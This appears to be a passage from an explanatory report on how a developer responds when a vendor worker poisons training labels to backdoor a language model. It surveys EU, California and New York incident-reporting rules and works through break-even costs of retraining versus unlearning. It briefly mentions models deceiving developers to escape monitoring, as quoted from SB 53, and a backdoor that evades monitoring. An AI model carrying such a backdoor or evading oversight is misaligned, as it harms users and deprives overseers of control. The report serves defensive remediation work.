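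| New York | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Usually not covered, even once in force |

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to report serious incidents. The voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets deadlines according to the harm. A developer has two days to report if its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A break-in at a vendor would not normally count as a cybersecurity breach under these rules, because the model must have been involved in causing the breach.

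The code's rules on risk reports are more likely to apply. A developer must update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. The code's examples include near misses and evidence that the original assessment was materially inaccurate. A backdoor that made the model help with a biological weapon would clearly qualify, but one that made it give bad advice about a tax form might not. After approving an update, the developer has five business days to give it to the EU's AI Office.

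If the poisoned model causes a serious incident, the code calls for an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs and outputs involved. The developer has to update its report every four weeks until the incident is resolved and keep the documents for at least five years.

Separate duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a July amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for many systems and August 2, 2028 for others.

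California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or injury
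- harm from a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- deception by a model against its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit it, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Tampering with labels changes the weights without the developer's permission, so it could arguably fall under the first item, but only after someone has died or been hurt. The fourth item, the only one that doesn't require harm, might cover a backdoor that made a model evade monitoring in real use, but it wouldn't cover ordinary bad advice.

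New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has nearly the same definition. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Chip Dispatch mistakenly gave the date as November 2026, when registration opened. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. Fines for large developers can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

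The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. A developer could use that right to blame its vendor, although the act doesn't say that the argument should succeed. The developer would need records showing which firm altered the labels.

Even a reported case might never become public by name. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

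A repair can trigger new reporting and assessment requirements. California requires developers to publish a report before or when they deploy a substantially modified frontier model. Under the EU code, if a deliberate change to a model requires an updated risk report, the developer must finish a full risk assessment before releasing the change. These rules make sense for a new capability, but they could delay an urgent repair. Rolling back to a version the developer has already assessed may be quicker.

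Laws on personal data are separate. A vendor may have to notify workers whose information was stolen even if nobody touched a label.

### The break-even calculation

Let C be the cost of a remedy, p the chance that serious harm still occurs after it, and H the size of that harm in dollars. The expected total cost of a remedy is C + pH. With r for retraining and u for unlearning, retraining is the better choice when

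(pᵤ − pᵣ) × H > Cᵣ − Cᵤ.

The left side is the expected harm that retraining prevents beyond what unlearning would prevent. The right side is the extra cost. Suppose retraining costs $8 million and leaves a 5% chance of harm, while unlearning costs $0.5 million and leaves a 30% chance. Retraining then costs $7.5 million more and reduces the chance by 25 percentage points, so the break-even harm is

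$7.5 million / 0.25 = $30 million.

If the harm would be $100 million, the expected total cost is $13 million for retraining and $30.5 million for unlearning. If the harm would be $10 million, the expected total cost is $8.5 million for retraining and $3.5 million for unlearning.

The break-even point depends heavily on the probabilities, which nobody can estimate well. It falls to about $17 million if unlearning leaves a 50% chance of harm, and rises to $150 million if unlearning leaves only a 10% chance. It also rises if the weights have been released. If a third of the harm would come from old copies that no repair can reach, retraining's advantage over unlearning shrinks by a third, and the break-even point rises from $30 million to $45 million.

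The choice of remedy also depends on whose losses the developer counts. Suppose a backdoor would cost the developer $20 million in lawsuits and lost business, and cost other people $40 million that they could never recover. A developer that considers only its own losses would choose unlearning, because $20 million is below the break-even point. It should retrain if it counts everyone's losses, because the $60 million total is above that point. Liability rules narrow the gap between the developer's losses and the total only if injured people can prove what happened and the responsible company can pay.

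A developer can also try unlearning first and retrain only if a test finds that the backdoor survived. Suppose the test catches 80% of surviving backdoors and never raises a false alarm. The developer then has to retrain 24% of the time, so the expected cost is

$0.5 million + 0.24 × $8 million = $2.42 million.

The remaining chance of harm is 7.2%, with 6% from backdoors that the test misses and 1.2% from retraining that fails. This plan beats unlearning alone if the harm exceeds about $8 million, and immediate retraining if the harm is below about $254 million. It looks like the best choice over this wide range of harm, at least for a developer that knows the trigger and can contain the model during testing.

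The advantage nearly disappears if the trigger is unknown. With a test that catches only 10% of surviving backdoors, immediate retraining is better than this plan once the harm exceeds about $33 million. The calculation also somewhat favors the plan, because it assumes that retraining works just as well after unlearning has failed. If unlearning failed because some labels were not identified, retraining may fail for the same reason.

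### Theft, careless work and a suspected backdoor

The $30 million figure applies when a backdoor is confirmed and the developer has found all 6,000 of S's labels. The table changes those assumptions. In the two theft cases, the alternative to retraining is to leave the model alone, because there is no known behavior to unlearn. All the probabilities are invented.

| Situation | Chance of harm with the cheaper option | Chance of harm after retraining | Retraining pays if the harm exceeds |
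|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, and records show that no label changed | 0.1% | 0.005% | $8.4 billion |
| Theft, and nobody can tell whether labels changed | 2% | 0.1% | $421 million |
| Suspected backdoor, 10% likely, behavior unknown | 8% | 0.5% | $100 million |
| Confirmed backdoor, all 6,000 labels found | 30% | 5% | $30 million |
| Confirmed backdoor, 1,200 labels missing | 30% | 90% | Never |
| The same, but the developer drops the whole tax project | 30% | 5% | $31 million |

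If the thief had no write access, the developer has almost no reason to retrain. The money would be better spent on replacing stolen credentials, notifying affected people and changing any tests the thief may have read.

Careless work causes harm that is nearly certain but small. If S's errors make tax answers slightly worse and cost the developer $1 million before its next scheduled training run, an $8 million retrain would cost more than it saves. Unlearning is also poorly suited to scattered errors. The developer can leave S's labels out of the next run, or replace them for $408,000 if it needs them. It can also ask V for a refund, though a vendor in liquidation, like Sama, may be unable to pay one.

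A suspected backdoor is the hardest case because the developer may be paying to remove something that doesn't exist. The 8% in the table is a 10% chance that there is a backdoor multiplied by an 80% chance that it survives unlearning without a known target. More investigation could be very valuable. Confirming the backdoor would lower the break-even harm from $100 million to $10 million if nothing else changed, and ruling it out would save the whole cost of the repair. Containment makes sense while the investigation continues.

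The row with 1,200 missing labels is based on the assumption that a backdoor usually survives retraining when a fifth of the manipulated data remains, which is in line with Goel and colleagues' results on image classifiers. Retraining is then more expensive and less effective than unlearning, so no amount of potential harm justifies it. Dropping all 9,000 labels from V's tax project solves the problem if S worked on nothing else, but it requires replacing 3,000 sound labels at a cost of $255,000.

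Better records would have avoided that expense, and the worse the existing records are, the more better ones would save. A developer that couldn't tell which project S had worked on would have to drop all 60,000 of V's labels. Replacing the 54,000 sound ones would cost about $4.6 million at the same price.

Records could save even more after a theft. Suppose the possible harm is $1 billion and nobody can tell whether the intruder changed any labels. Leaving the model alone has an expected cost of $20 million and retraining has an expected total cost of $9 million, so the developer retrains. With a hash from the day before the break-in, which costs almost nothing to keep, the developer may be able to confirm that every label is intact and leave the model alone at an expected cost of $1 million.

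Clean checkpoints are cheap to store. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, which costs about $50 a month at typical cloud prices of two or three cents per gigabyte.
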